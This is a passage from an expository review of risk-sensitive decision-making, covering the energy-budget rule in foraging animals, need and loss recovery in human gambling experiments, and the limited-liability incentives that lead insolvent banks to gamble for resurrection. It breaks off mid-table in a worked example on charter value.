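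Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed the tests of the rule again in 2013. Houston and Rosenström report that only 10 of 35 studies with variable amounts had found the predicted switch. The proportion of failures had risen over the years. If this review counted studies in the same way as the earlier one, the additional studies, about 16 of them, had found only two more switches. Kacelnik and El Mouden concluded that sensitivity to risk has no adaptive value of its own and is a by-product of how animals process information.

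Shafir's 2000 meta-analysis drew on much of the same evidence but reached a conclusion more favorable to the rule. Shafir measured how strongly the animals preferred one option, rather than sorting studies into successes and failures, and found that the strength of preference depended on the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Lim and colleagues cite this as support for the rule because Shafir's regressions allowed for risk aversion on positive budgets and risk-seeking on negative ones. But Houston and Rosenström call Shafir's model descriptive. It takes the direction of preference from the energy-budget rule and adds an account of its strength, so it is weak evidence that the rule predicts the direction correctly.

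No newer meta-analysis has settled the matter. In 2023, Houston and Rosenström wrote that the general reviews were out of date and called for a full new one. Their own shorter survey includes experiments with two equally likely outcomes in which rats, pigeons, gorillas, orangutans, capuchins and macaques sought variable amounts, so it is no longer safe to say that animals avoid them.

Small changes in procedure can also greatly affect risk preferences. Macaques have repeatedly sought risk in laboratory tasks but avoided it when foraging in a large enclosure. With the same odds, gorillas and orangutans were indifferent to risk when a single cup might or might not hide food, but sought it when they had to pick the right cup from several.

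### Explanations that need no budget

If most animals treat variable amounts and variable delays differently whether or not they are hungry, the explanation may lie in how they perceive and learn about food. There are three main proposals.

An animal's preference for variable delays may depend on how it works out its rate of intake. Suppose one feeder delivers a seed after 10 seconds, and another after either 5 or 15, equally often. Over a long session, both give the same number of seeds per minute of waiting. But an animal might work out a rate for each visit and average those rates. The constant feeder then gives 0.1 seeds per second, and the variable one gives the average of 1/5 and 1/15, about 0.13. Such an animal prefers the variable feeder, and would be indifferent only if the constant delay were cut to 7.5 seconds, the harmonic mean of 5 and 15.

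Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, tested this by adjusting a fixed delay until starlings valued it the same as a variable one. The birds became indifferent when the fixed delay was very close to the harmonic mean of the variable delays. For the coal tits, the same calculation predicts 6.1 seconds, somewhat below the 8.5 seconds they settled at in the cold.

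Per-visit averaging can also explain caution about variable amounts if larger servings take longer to eat, but this explanation has not held up as well. Bateson and colleagues gave twelve wild hummingbirds flowers that varied either in nectar volume or in sugar concentration. The theory predicted that the birds would avoid variable volumes and seek variable concentrations, but they were indifferent to variable volumes and avoided variable concentrations.

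Another proposal relies on Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference an animal can detect is proportional to the size of what it is judging. A memory of seven seeds should therefore be less precise than a memory of one. Suppose a bird recalls one past serving from each station and picks the station with the larger. It recalls about four seeds from the constant station, and either about one or about seven from the variable station. When it recalls the serving of one, that memory is almost always smaller than the memory of four, but the memory of seven is imprecise enough that it isn't always larger.

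Houston and Rosenström cite an estimate for starlings in which the standard deviation of a memory is 0.4 times its mean. With that figure, the bird in this example picks the variable station 43% of the time. If the numbers are seconds of delay instead of seeds, and the bird prefers the smaller, it picks the variable station 57% of the time. For the choice that Abreu and Kacelnik gave their starlings, the model predicts they would take the gamble only about 35% of the time, whether or not they were hungry.

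This model explains the difference between amounts and delays with a single assumption, but some of its predictions are clearly wrong. It always predicts risk aversion when two amounts are equally likely, so it cannot account for the macaques, rats and apes that sought risk. It also predicts more erratic choices than animals make. When pigeons chose between two feeders with variable delays, one of them slower on average, the model predicted that they would pick the slower one at least a quarter of the time, but they rarely did.

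The third proposal is about learning. Animals learn to value a signal more when food follows it quickly, and this effect weakens as the delay grows, steeply at first and then more slowly. If a variable delay is sometimes very short, the short delays may add more to the signal's value than the long ones take away. If doubling a serving less than doubles what the animal learns from it, variable amounts should have less effect than constant ones.

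Houston and Rosenström object that this argument applies Jensen's inequality to a process that may not take averages. An animal that gives more weight to recent meals could come to prefer either option, depending on the order of good and bad outcomes. Learning probably influences these choices, but not necessarily always in the same direction.

None of the three accounts predicts a complete switch in preference when the budget changes. Blurrier or sharper memories in hungry animals could change the strength of a preference, as in the coal tits, but could not reverse it. Kacelnik and Bateson, who favour explanations of this kind, wrote that only the reported switches kept them from abandoning the budget theory entirely.

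### How far the defences go

Defenders of the rule often point to body size. A pigeon can live for a long time at 80% of its normal weight, so a single bad day doesn't threaten it, while a junco or a shrew has only small reserves. Lim and colleagues argue that the rule was meant only for small animals in winter. The data support them, since Kacelnik and Bateson found that small birds were more likely than large ones to respond to their energy budgets.

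Body size is hard to separate from method in these experiments. All five bird experiments that found a complete switch came from Caraco and colleagues or from Moore and Simm, who followed their methods. The earlier experiments with variable delays had all used larger birds. Coal tits are tiny, so testing them could help separate size from delay, and most of them kept seeking variable delays even when warm and well fed. Wild chickadees, also tiny, stayed risk-averse at two very different rates of intake, though the experimenter calculated that they were on positive budgets throughout. The body-size defence is reasonable, but it narrows a general rule about foraging to very small animals, and even for them the evidence is thin.

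A second defence is that the manipulations were too weak or of the wrong kind. Experimenters do not let their animals starve, and an animal may not detect the kind of shortage that the experiment creates. If juncos have evolved to gamble when it is cold, for instance, rationing their food in a warm room might not make them gamble.

This explanation may well be true in some cases, but it can be used to explain away any failure of the rule unless the experimenters check separately that the animals noticed. Bautista and colleagues did check, and found that in the cold their coal tits lost about a tenth of their weight, hopped around less, and pecked sooner when food became available. The birds' budget clearly affected them, but three of the four still sought risk on both budgets.

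Timing is a more plausible explanation for the rule's failures. Kacelnik and Bateson describe a model by Houston and McNamara in which a bird can starve during the day as well as at night. Its best policy is to play safe at nearly every level of reserves, and to gamble only if its reserves are still too low shortly before dusk. Many experiments may therefore have tested for risk-seeking at hours when a bird following this policy would avoid risk. However, the model makes the early results that supported the rule harder to explain, since Caraco's juncos began gambling with several hours of daylight left.

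The gradual rule has a similar problem. It allows indifference or even the wrong preference far from the requirement, so the starlings, which were losing weight but may have been far from death, may not contradict it. But Caraco's juncos had their strongest preferences when they were about 300 seeds above or below the requirement, and their weakest when within 20 seeds of it. The gradual rule predicts indifference close to the requirement if the requirement is uncertain. It also allows strong preferences far from the requirement, but gives no reason to expect them, or for them to be so consistent.

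A better test would look at what animals do after winning or losing a gamble. A bird that follows the energy-budget rule should keep gambling after a loss, because it is now further behind, and may turn cautious after a win. If learning drives the choice, the opposite should happen, because a win makes the variable option more attractive. Houston and Rosenström report that rats, monkeys and people often repeat a gamble after a good outcome and leave it after a bad one. The energy-budget rule never predicts leaving after a loss. However, these animals may not have been near a survival threshold, so the pattern is stronger evidence against the rule as a general account of choice than as an account of starving birds.

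Caraco checked the order of the juncos' choices and found that each choice was statistically independent of the one before. The waits between servings offset any gain from luck, so a win never improved a junco's energy budget, and under the energy-budget rule the bird had no reason to change its choice.

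## People below a target: need and the urge to recover losses

The energy-budget rule should be easier to test in people than in juncos, because an experimenter can tell a person exactly how much they need. But people also remember what they used to have, so someone who has been losing may gamble to get back to where they started even if they don't need to.

Prospect theory, published by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, explains this second motive. In the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, often what they had before the choice. The value function is concave for gains and convex for losses, so people avoid risk when choosing among gains and seek it when choosing among losses. The function is also steeper for losses, so a loss counts about twice as much as a gain of the same size.

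### Where need and past losses predict different choices

Suppose a tenant starts the evening with $100 and must pay rent at midnight. The last bet available before then is a fair coin toss to win or lose $40.

| Money now | Rent due | Money after the toss | Need predicts | Prospect theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60, after losing $40 | $50 | $100 or $20 | Keep the $60 | Toss |
| $140, after winning $40 | $160 | $180 or $100 | Toss | Keep the $140 |

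In the first row the tenant can already pay the rent, so the toss only adds a risk of eviction. But compared with the starting $100, keeping the $60 is a certain loss of $40, while the toss gives an even chance of losing nothing or $80. If the pain of a loss grows with its square root, the certain loss scores 6.3 and the toss averages a less painful 4.5. In the second row the same scores measure pleasure instead of pain, so the tenant should keep the money even though it won't cover the rent.

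The predictions differ only because the reference point is the starting $100. If the tenant measures everything from the rent, $140 is a loss of $20, and the square-root function with losses counting double predicts that the tenant will take the toss there and keep the $60 in the first row. Prospect theory then makes the same predictions as need, so an experiment can separate the two motives only if participants' losses are unrelated to their requirement.

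### Experiments with an earnings requirement

The human experiments most similar to the junco experiments use points instead of food. In *Risk-Sensitive Choice in Humans as a Function of an Earnings Budget*, Pietras and Hackenberg (2001) had three adults choose repeatedly between a fixed and a variable number of points. Participants could exchange their points for money only if they earned enough in a block of trials. They generally chose the fixed option when it was enough to meet the requirement and the variable option when it was not, and they gambled most when the requirement was strictest.

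Pietras, Locey and Hackenberg (2003), in *Human Risky Choice Under Temporal Constraints*, did the same with time. Four adults had to complete five trials within a time limit for their points to count, and on each trial they chose between a fixed and a variable duration with the same mean. They strongly preferred the fixed duration when the limit was generous and the variable one when it was tight. This full reversal is unlike the pattern in the earlier reviews, where almost all the animals preferred variable delays whether or not they were hungry. Within a block, the participants' choices also often matched the best policy given the time already used and the trials left.

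Seven participants is a very small sample, though each faced both kinds of budget. Mishra and Lalumière (2010), in *You can't always get what you want*, found the same shift in 115 young men and women, who moved from avoiding risk to seeking it when need was high. The shift appeared whether participants were told the odds or had to learn them by trying the options, and it remained after the analysis controlled for sex and each person's general appetite for risk.

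A deadline can also raise risk-taking by itself. Xing, Meng and colleagues discuss the "ending effect", a tendency to take more risk in the last round of a series, in *Motivated to Gain* (2019). An experimenter who sees people gamble on their final choice therefore needs a comparison group with no requirement to meet.

*Keep your budget together! Investigating determinants on risky decision-making about losses* (Wyszynski and Diederich, 2022) included such a comparison and also varied how the options were described. It analysed the choices of 43 students, who began each block of 104 trials with 5,600 points. Each trial put about 20 to 80 of those points at stake. The student could keep a fixed share of them or gamble on keeping all or none, and in 96 of the trials both options had the same average outcome. A student who ended below the requirement earned nothing for that block.

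| Points required | Share of choices that were gambles | Blocks that ended below the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | – |
| 2,800 | 59.9% | 10.5% |
| 3,600 | 62.6% | 98.8% |

Wyszynski and Diederich take the rise in gambling as evidence that need increases risk-taking, but the rise fits the energy-budget rule less well than this suggests. The students finished with about 3,000 points on average under all three requirements, so they could expect to meet a requirement of 2,800 by playing safe. Under the rule, they should have gambled less with that requirement than with none, but they gambled slightly more.

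The requirement of 3,600 points was almost impossible to meet. Gambling on every trial would have given the final total a standard deviation of roughly 255 points, so a student with an expected total of 3,000 would have reached 3,600 in about one block in a hundred. The weak response is unsurprising, because the choice made so little difference to the chance of success.

The wording had a larger effect. Students gambled 65.5% of the time when the screen showed the sure option as points lost, and 55.0% when it showed the same option as points kept. This is the framing effect, which prospect theory explains as a shift in the reference point.

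It is unclear whether need weakens the framing effect. *Beyond gains and losses* (2012) used a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, in which one programme saves 200 for certain and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Wyszynski and Diederich report that it found a framing effect only when the problem set no minimum number to save. However, *Framing effects and risk-sensitive decision making* (2012) found that people gambled most when high need was combined with a negative description, so need does not always replace framing as a motive for taking risks.

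Wyszynski and Diederich also looked for a change as students used up their points. Only about one in six behaved differently before and after the halfway mark, and not all of those became more cautious. They found much the same in data from *Need, frames, and time constraints in risky decision-making*, in which participants collected points toward a minimum. This conflicts with the moment-to-moment adjustment that Pietras and colleagues saw. However, five trials are much easier to keep track of than 104, and the screen in the 2022 experiment did not show how many trials were left.

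### The break-even effect

The best-known evidence on gambling after losses comes from Thaler and Johnson's real-money experiments in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990). People who had just won took more risk, as though they were playing with the casino's money. According to the summary in *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, people who had just lost mostly took less risk than before, except when a gamble offered a chance to win the loss back. Thaler and Johnson called this exception the break-even effect.

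Prospect theory alone does not predict this pattern. If someone who is down $30 measures outcomes from where they started, the theory predicts that they will accept a fair coin toss for $10, because being down $20 and being down $40 are both losses and the value function is convex for losses. But people tended to refuse bets like this that could not bring them back to even. Thaler and Johnson had to add a rule for how people combine earlier results with the current bet.

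Breaking even seems to work like a requirement that people set for themselves. *When risk seeking becomes a tactical necessity* studied people with a "prevention" motivation, meaning a concern with keeping things as they are. After a loss, this motivation was associated with more risk-taking if only the risky option could restore the original position, and with less if a safer option could too. It had no association with risk-taking if neither option could. An agent with a real requirement should behave the same way.

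Outside the laboratory, people who want to break even don't necessarily bet more dangerously. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* followed individual bettors on horse races and found that they played safe after losses while still preferring bets that could bring them back to even. A bettor can do both by staking less at longer odds, as the University of Eastern Finland explains in its press release on the research. Someone who is down $20 can recover it with a $20 bet at even money or a $5 bet at four to one. If both bets are fair, the second has a quarter of the variance but wins much less often.

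Other experiments show that being behind does not reliably make people gamble. *Multiple timescales of temporal context in risky choice* found more risk-taking when people's total earnings had risen above what they expected. *Decision-Making Under Risk* (Yang, 2005) found that participants who were losing in an investment game became more risk-averse as their wealth fell. Their preference reversed when they were very close to a financial goal, but only if the goal was well defined.

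### The desperation threshold

Poverty might make people cautious because they cannot absorb a loss, or reckless because they have little left to lose. Benoît de Courson and Daniel Nettle proposed that each is true at a different level of resources. In their model, people have a "desperation threshold", the amount that covers their basic needs. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* (2023) supports this assumption with descriptions of real communities, such as the political scientist James Scott's account of a "danger zone" for peasant farmers in Asia. These needs can be social as well as physical, since people also want to keep others' respect.

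The latest version comes from de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*. If x is a person's resources above or below the threshold, their utility is

U(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), plus x/50 when x is above zero

The first term is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the threshold. The second adds a slow, steady gain for people whose basic needs are secure. As de Courson and colleagues point out, the function never changes, so the model describes people responding to payoffs rather than developing a new taste for risk.

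Suppose such a person can have an even chance of €800 or a certain sum. With x in hundreds of euros, the certain sum they would value equally is:

| Resources before the choice | Certain sum worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|
| €1,000 above the threshold | €400 |
| €200 above | €196 |
| At the threshold | €140 |
| €400 below | €415 |
| €600 below | €585 |

A risk-neutral person would value the gamble at €400. Someone at the threshold would accept much less for certain to avoid the gamble, while someone €600 below it would turn down a certain €500, because €500 would still leave them short. People switch from avoiding risk to seeking it about €400 below the threshold rather than at it, because the gamble can only add money and a person at the threshold has already met their needs.

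De Courson and colleagues tested the model on 232 French and 240 British adults, who answered a survey once a month for up to a year from September 2022. Each survey asked people to choose between an even chance of €800 and a certain sum, which rose in steps from €100 to €700. Risk-taking was the number of times they chose the gamble, 2.3 out of seven on average. (The gambles were hypothetical.)

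The researchers measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared household income with spending on housing, local taxes, water and energy. The subjective one combined people's estimates of their risk of destitution and of losing a suitable home or job.

The model predicts a V-shape, with risk-taking falling as resources fall and then rising again at the bottom. De Courson and colleagues found this shape when they used the subjective measure and fitted two straight lines that met at a turning point. Both slopes were statistically significant, and the one below the turning point was 19 times as steep as the one above, but only 3.9% of the answers lay below that point. A curved fit to the same data was not significantly better than a single straight line, and they found no convincing upturn with the objective measure.

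Extreme answers show the pattern more simply:

| Group | Never chose the gamble | Chose it more than four times |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| Lowest 5% on the objective measure | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Lowest 5% on the subjective measure | 23.7% | 12.0% |

Choosing the gamble more than four times means preferring it to a guaranteed sum larger than the gamble's average payoff. This was twice as common among the people who felt most at risk, but only a small minority did it, and most poor participants were cautious. The 12% is only about 29 answers, and probably fewer people, because the same people answered month after month. The significance tests for this table treat the answers as independent, so the results look stronger than they should.

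The survey cannot show that poverty caused the gambling. Reckless people may become poor, or anxious people may both overestimate their risk of destitution and answer the questions about gambles wildly. De Courson and colleagues tried to rule out confusion as an explanation by checking for inconsistent answers, which were no more common among poorer participants.

Following the same people over time gives better evidence, but the findings conflict. An earlier analysis of the same survey found that people took fewer risks when their objective resources fell. But in a large panel of older Americans, Akesaka and colleagues found that people who depended heavily on social security took more risks shortly before their payments arrived. The threshold model can explain both results if most of the Europeans stayed above the threshold and many of the Americans dropped below it each month. But without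 an independent measure of the threshold, the model could explain almost any change in risk-taking.

### Rigidity under threat

Organisation researchers have a different account of how people respond to trouble. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that a threat makes individuals, groups and organisations take in less information and concentrate control in fewer hands, so they fall back on what they know best. A threat in this theory is an external event that people expect to harm their vital interests (Amabile and Conti, 1999), which would often include a shortfall.

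Rigidity differs from risk aversion. A company that has always grown by making large acquisitions would be rigid if it responded to a crisis with another one. Staw and colleagues also expected groups to unite mainly when they blamed an outside cause and thought they could win. If they blamed themselves or expected to lose, control would loosen and dissent would grow.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. Staw and colleagues built it from existing research, and most of the studies of individuals they used dated from the 1940s and 1950s. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of later work and concluded that researchers had done little to develop the theory and still needed to establish which threats cause rigidity.

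Some evidence that seems to favour rigidity fits a threshold explanation equally well. Wyszynski and Diederich describe studies from the early 1980s in which managers took more risk when returns were below their target, but became less risk-seeking or even risk-averse when a loss could bankrupt the firm. Fear may have made them rigid. But the most important threshold is solvency, and a manager whose firm is below its profit target but still solvent has reason to avoid a bet that could bankrupt it.

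The experiments with points and coin tosses cannot settle the question either, because none of them gave participants a familiar response to fall back on. A better experiment would first train half the participants to choose the steady option routinely and the other half to choose the variable one. It would then raise the requirement for some participants and impose an unrelated loss on others.

If need drives the choice, both training groups should switch to the variable option once the steady one is no longer enough, and an unrelated loss should make no difference. If people want to recover losses, those who have lost should gamble when a win would recover the loss, even if they have already met the requirement. If threat makes people rigid, each group should keep to its own routine, and more firmly as the threat grows. The experimenter should also record how much information people look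 up before choosing, because a person can stay with the steady option after weighing both. Staw and colleagues' theory predicts that threatened people will look at less information.

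## Limited liability: when someone else pays for the worst losses

A bird gambles because it needs a certain amount of food, but a company's owners can gain from a gamble without needing any particular amount, because their liability is limited. If the company can't repay its debts, its shareholders lose only what they invested, and the lenders bear the remaining losses.

Limited liability moves risk from owners to lenders without removing any of it, as Jensen and Meckling (1976) point out in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*. They compare the owner's position to playing poker with almost entirely borrowed money. Someone who had put $10,000 into a company and borrowed $100 million would want projects with enormous payoffs, even ones very unlikely to succeed.

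### Equity as an option

Write A for the value of a company's assets on the day its debts fall due, and D for the amount it owes. The owners receive

max(A − D, 0)

and the lenders receive the rest, which is D or A, whichever is smaller. If the company owes 100, its owners get 30 when the assets are worth 130, and nothing when they are worth 100, 95 or 50.

A call option has the same payoff. It is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price on a fixed date, so its holder buys if the asset is worth more than that price and otherwise lets the option expire. In *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, Black and Scholes (1973) observed that shareholders in an indebted company hold such an option. In effect, the lenders own the company's assets, and the shareholders can buy them back by repaying the debt. In *On the pricing of corporate debt*, Merton (1973) used the same idea to value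 a company's debt.

Variance makes the option more valuable. The owners' payoff is flat up to D and then rises one for one with the assets, so it is convex, and Jensen's inequality favours the gamble. Suppose the company owes 100 and its assets average 100. If they are certain to be worth 100, the owners get nothing. With an even chance of 110 or 90 they get 5 on average, and with an even chance of 140 or 60 they get 20. The good outcome improves each time, while the bad one can't get any worse for them. (A computer program has the same incentive if its measure of cost stops counting at a cap.)

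The owners still prefer risk above the threshold, where the bird becomes cautious. If the company has 105 for certain and owes 100, the owners get 5. An even chance of 135 or 75 has the same average for the company, but the owners get either 35 or nothing, an average of 17.5. Owners who care only about their average payoff should therefore take the gamble. A bird that needed 100 units would refuse it, because it turns certain survival into an even chance of death.

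The size of the incentive depends on how close the company is to its limit. The Black-Scholes option-pricing formula gives these values for the shares of a company that must repay 100 in a year, with interest rates at zero. Volatility is the standard deviation of the assets' yearly return.

| Volatility | Shares if assets are now worth 50 | If worth 95 | If worth 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0 | 1.9 | 50.0 |
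| 20% | 0.0 | 5.5 | 50.2 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 13.1 | 53.9 |

Doubling volatility from 10% to 20% nearly triples the value of the shares when the assets are worth just less than the debt, but barely changes it when they are worth far more or far less. These figures are only a guide, because the formula takes the value of the assets as given. Jensen and Meckling warn that it is not strictly correct when debt changes how the owners run the company.

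Banks operate near this limit much more of the time than other companies do. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, report that debt funded more than 90% of the average bank's assets in their data, compared with 52% in a sample of non-financial firms. A bank's owners can therefore lose their entire stake if its assets fall in value by a tenth.

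### A bank that owes more than it has

Suppose a bank has assets worth 95 and owes its depositors 100. It can keep those assets or take a gamble that leaves it with 130 or 50, with equal probability.

| | Assets | Owners receive | Deposits the assets cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold steady | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Gamble and win | 130 | 30 | 100 |
| Gamble and lose | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Average of the gamble | 90 | 15 | 75 |

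The gamble lowers the average value of the assets by 5, yet the owners gain 15. In Jensen and Meckling's general relation, the owners' gain equals the amount they take from the lenders minus the fall in the company's total value. Here that is 20 minus 5. Owners with nothing left to lose will accept very bad gambles. An even chance of 102 or nothing would cut the average value of the assets almost in half, to 51, and still give the owners an average gain of 1.

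Economists call it gambling for resurrection when an insolvent or nearly insolvent bank takes a risky bet because success would restore it and others would bear most of the losses from failure. Even the most risk-averse owners have no reason to refuse the bet, since they get nothing if the bank holds steady and nothing if the bet fails. This is an extreme case of the fallback that Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer analysed, and an observer could not infer the owners' attitude to risk from seeing them gamble.

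Owners have little reason to save the bank by safer means. If they put in 6 of their own money, the assets would rise to 101 and they would get back only 1, because the other 5 would go toward repaying the depositors in full. Jensen and Meckling credit Stewart Myers with the general point that owners of an indebted company may turn down a profitable investment when the lenders would get most of the benefit.

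Owners can sometimes do better by taking money out of the bank than by gambling. If the bank could pay a dividend of 20 today, they would have 20 for certain, which is more than the gamble's average of 15. Black and Scholes describe the extreme case, in which a company sells everything it has, pays the proceeds to its shareholders and leaves the lenders with nothing. Loan contracts restrict dividends for this reason. So limited liability leads to gambling mainly when lenders or regulators have blocked the simpler ways of taking money out.

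### Deposit insurance as a put option

If a government insures the deposits, depositors get their 100 whatever the bank does, and the insurer makes up the difference. It pays

max(D − A, 0)

which is 5 if the bank holds steady. If the bank gambles, the insurer pays nothing or 50, an average of 25.

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed that this is the payoff of a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. In effect, the bank can sell its assets to the insurer for the full amount of its deposits, however little the assets are worth.

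The put and the owners' call are two descriptions of the same position:

max(A − D, 0) = (A − D) + max(D − A, 0)

The owners' payoff equals the bank's net worth plus the insurer's payment. If the bank holds steady, the owners get −5 plus 5, or 0. If it gambles, they get −10 plus 25 on average, or 15. The gamble lowers the bank's expected net worth by 5 but raises the insurer's expected payment by 20, so the owners' entire gain of 15 comes from the insurer.

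An insurer can use the option formula to calculate its premium. The inputs include the value and volatility of the insured firm's assets, as the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains. For the bank with assets of 95, a year's insurance is worth 6.9 at a volatility of 10% and 18.1 at 40%. If the insurer charges the same premium in both cases, the owners have a reason to choose the higher volatility.

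Ben-David and colleagues cite an argument by Buser, Chen and Kane that, in addition to premiums, insured banks pay an implicit price by accepting the insurer's limits on what they may do.

### What the argument for gambling assumes

The arithmetic shows what would benefit the owners. Predicting that a real bank will gamble requires assuming that the owners control the choice, that the losses fall on others, that creditors do not react, that a suitable gamble is available, and that the owners lose nothing else of value if the bank fails. All of these assumptions are open to challenge.

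Managers often control a bank's decisions, and they may have more to lose than its shareholders. A chief executive whose bank fails will probably lose the job and the value of skills that are useful mainly at that bank. A shareholder with many other investments loses much less. Ben-David and colleagues review research that supports this view, including a 1990 study by Saunders and colleagues that found US banks were riskier when shareholders controlled them.

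But fear of losing their job gives managers a reason to be cautious only while caution can save it. If a bank has assets worth 95, owes 100 and will certainly close unless its position improves, its manager will lose the job by playing safe but has an even chance of keeping it by gambling. The manager is like the bird that needs four seeds when the steady patch offers three. Career worries should make managers more careful than shareholders while a bank is sound, but could make them just as keen to gamble once it is insolvent.

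Supervisors can also take control of a bank's investment decisions. A bank can gamble for resurrection only while it is insolvent, or close to it, and still free to choose its own investments. A 1991 US law was meant to let regulators intervene while a troubled bank still had something to lose.

Lenders can protect themselves too, for example by charging for the risk in advance. Suppose an entrepreneur with no money wants to borrow 90 for one of two projects. The steady project returns 110 for certain, while the risky one returns 150 or 50 with equal probability, an average of 100. If lenders believe the entrepreneur will choose the steady project, they ask for only 90 back (ignoring interest), which leaves the entrepreneur 20. But after receiving the money, the entrepreneur can switch to the risky project, which raises their average payoff to 30 and cuts the lenders' to 70.

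Lenders who expect this will ask for 130. They then get 130 half the time and 50 otherwise, an average of 90, and the entrepreneur averages 10. The risky project is worth 10 less than the steady one, and the entrepreneur bears all of that loss. Jensen and Meckling conclude that borrowers should want to restrict their own choices. In this example, the entrepreneur would gain from a contract that ruled out the risky project, as long as enforcing it cost less than 10.

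This is a good objection to the idea that companies routinely exploit their lenders, but it applies less to a bank already in trouble. Such a bank did much of its borrowing when it looked sound, and a lender who has fixed the interest rate for years cannot raise it when the bank starts to gamble. Lenders whose loans fall due soon can demand a higher rate or withdraw their money, but insured depositors have little reason to do either, since they get their money back regardless.

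Loan conditions known as covenants can restrict a borrower after the loan is made, commonly by limiting dividends and further borrowing. Jensen and Meckling doubt that covenants could rule out every way of adding risk, because such covenants would have to cover most of what the company does, and the lenders would almost have to run it themselves. Covenants also sometimes prevent a company from making good investments.

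Even without supervision, a gamble helps the bank's owners only if it could raise the bank's assets above its debts. An equal chance of ending with 93 or 97 is worthless to the owners of the bank that owes 100, since neither outcome leaves them anything. But suddenly buying a far riskier asset might alarm the bank's lenders and supervisors.

Renewing bad loans is a less conspicuous way to gamble. Bruche and Llobet (2011), in *Walking Wounded or Living Dead?*, argue that limited liability gives insolvent banks a reason to keep doing it. Suppose a bank owes 100 and has 80 in good assets, plus a loan of 30 to a failing business. If it forecloses, it gets 15 back and has 95 in total. If it renews the loan, the business has a one-in-three chance of recovering and repaying everything. Otherwise, the bank gets nothing back from the loan.

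Renewing lowers the bank's average assets from 95 to 90 but raises the owners' average payoff from zero to 3.3. It also hides the loss, because as long as the accounts list the loan at its full 30, the bank appears to have assets of 110 and to be solvent. So a bank can gamble by renewing an existing loan, without buying anything new.

The owners may also lose something valuable that is not counted among the assets, such as a licence to run a profitable bank. The licence has value only if the bank survives, so owners who still have a good chance of keeping it have a reason to play safe.

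At least one of these assumptions must often be false. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed US banks on average reduced both their debt relative to assets and their observable risk, the opposite of what the full argument predicts. They also describe mixed evidence from other industries, including work by Gilje, who measured project risk directly and found that firms approaching distress chose safer projects. These findings concern the combined effect of all the assumptions, so they do not show whether limited liability itself encourages risk.

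### New England bankers and their wives' property

To test the liability assumption, researchers need to compare bankers who stand to lose different amounts but are otherwise similar. Comparing banks that chose different legal arrangements would prove little, because reckless bankers might choose the arrangement that protected them best.

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, found a better comparison in New England from 1867 to 1880. New marital property laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, which limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers in the same state could have different amounts at stake depending on when they married.

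Some bank managers had less liability because they had married after a change in the law. Their banks had higher leverage (more debt relative to their own capital), recognised losses more slowly, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest where the manager's liability had fallen most.

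That last result makes the study more convincing. Managers who married after a law were probably younger on average, and inexperience could explain some of the bad lending, but it would not so easily explain why the effect grew with the amount of property the law protected. The study also tests managers directly, so its findings do not depend on whether shareholders could get managers to take the risks they wanted.

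Larger losses in a depression are evidence that these bankers made more variable choices, but not necessarily that they were risk-seeking in the strict sense. The same banks may have earned more in good years, so the losses do not show that the risky loans had a worse average return. These bankers had less to lose throughout, and the option payoff predicts that people in that position will take more risk even at a sound bank, so they did not necessarily start gambling as their banks approached insolvency. The delay in recognising losses comes closest to gambling for resurrection, because a bank can only hide losses it has already made.

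## Why a future worth keeping makes an agent cautious

Limited liability gives a bank's owners a reason to gamble, but they also lose the bank's later profits if it fails. For example, a bank with assets of 105 and deposits of 100 might choose between playing safe and accepting an even chance of ending the year with assets of 140 or 60. V is the value to the owners of all later profits, which they receive only if the bank is still solvent.

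| | Owners receive now | Chance of keeping V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 5 | 100% | 5 + V |
| Gamble | 20 | 50% | 20 + V/2 |

The gamble brings the owners an extra 15 now but costs them half of V, so they should play safe if V is more than 30. More generally, caution is better when the value of the future times the extra chance of losing it exceeds the immediate gain. Economists call V the continuation value or, for a bank, the charter or franchise value.

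A valuable charter makes a bank's owners cautious only if playing safe keeps the bank open. If the bank has assets of 95 and will close unless it recovers, playing safe loses the charter's value, V, for certain, while an even chance of 130 or 50 is worth 15 + V/2 to the owners. A more valuable charter then makes them more willing to gamble, just as the fear of losing a job makes the bank's manager more willing to gamble.

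### Charter value

The value of a bank's future depends on how the bank will behave in that future, so V cannot simply be assumed. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking*, works out the two together. In the model, regulators close any bank that ends a year insolvent, and an open bank chooses its deposits, capital and risk each year. With an interest rate of r, the value v of an open bank is the highest it can get from

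this year's expected profit + (chance of staying open) × v / (1 + r)

Perfect competition drives v to zero. Such a bank has nothing to lose by closing, so the threat of closure does not restrain it.

Suppose a bank with some market power earns 5 every year by playing safe, and its owners take out the profit. At an interest rate of 10%, the future profits are worth 50, and the owners should play safe. Now suppose competition reduces the profit and the payoff from a winning gamble by the same amount.

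| Yearly profit from playing safe | Play safe | Gamble this year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 + 50 = 55 | 20 + 25 = 45 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 + 35 = 38.5 | 19.25 + 17.5 = 36.75 |
| 3 | 3 + 30 = 33 | 19 + 15 = 34 |

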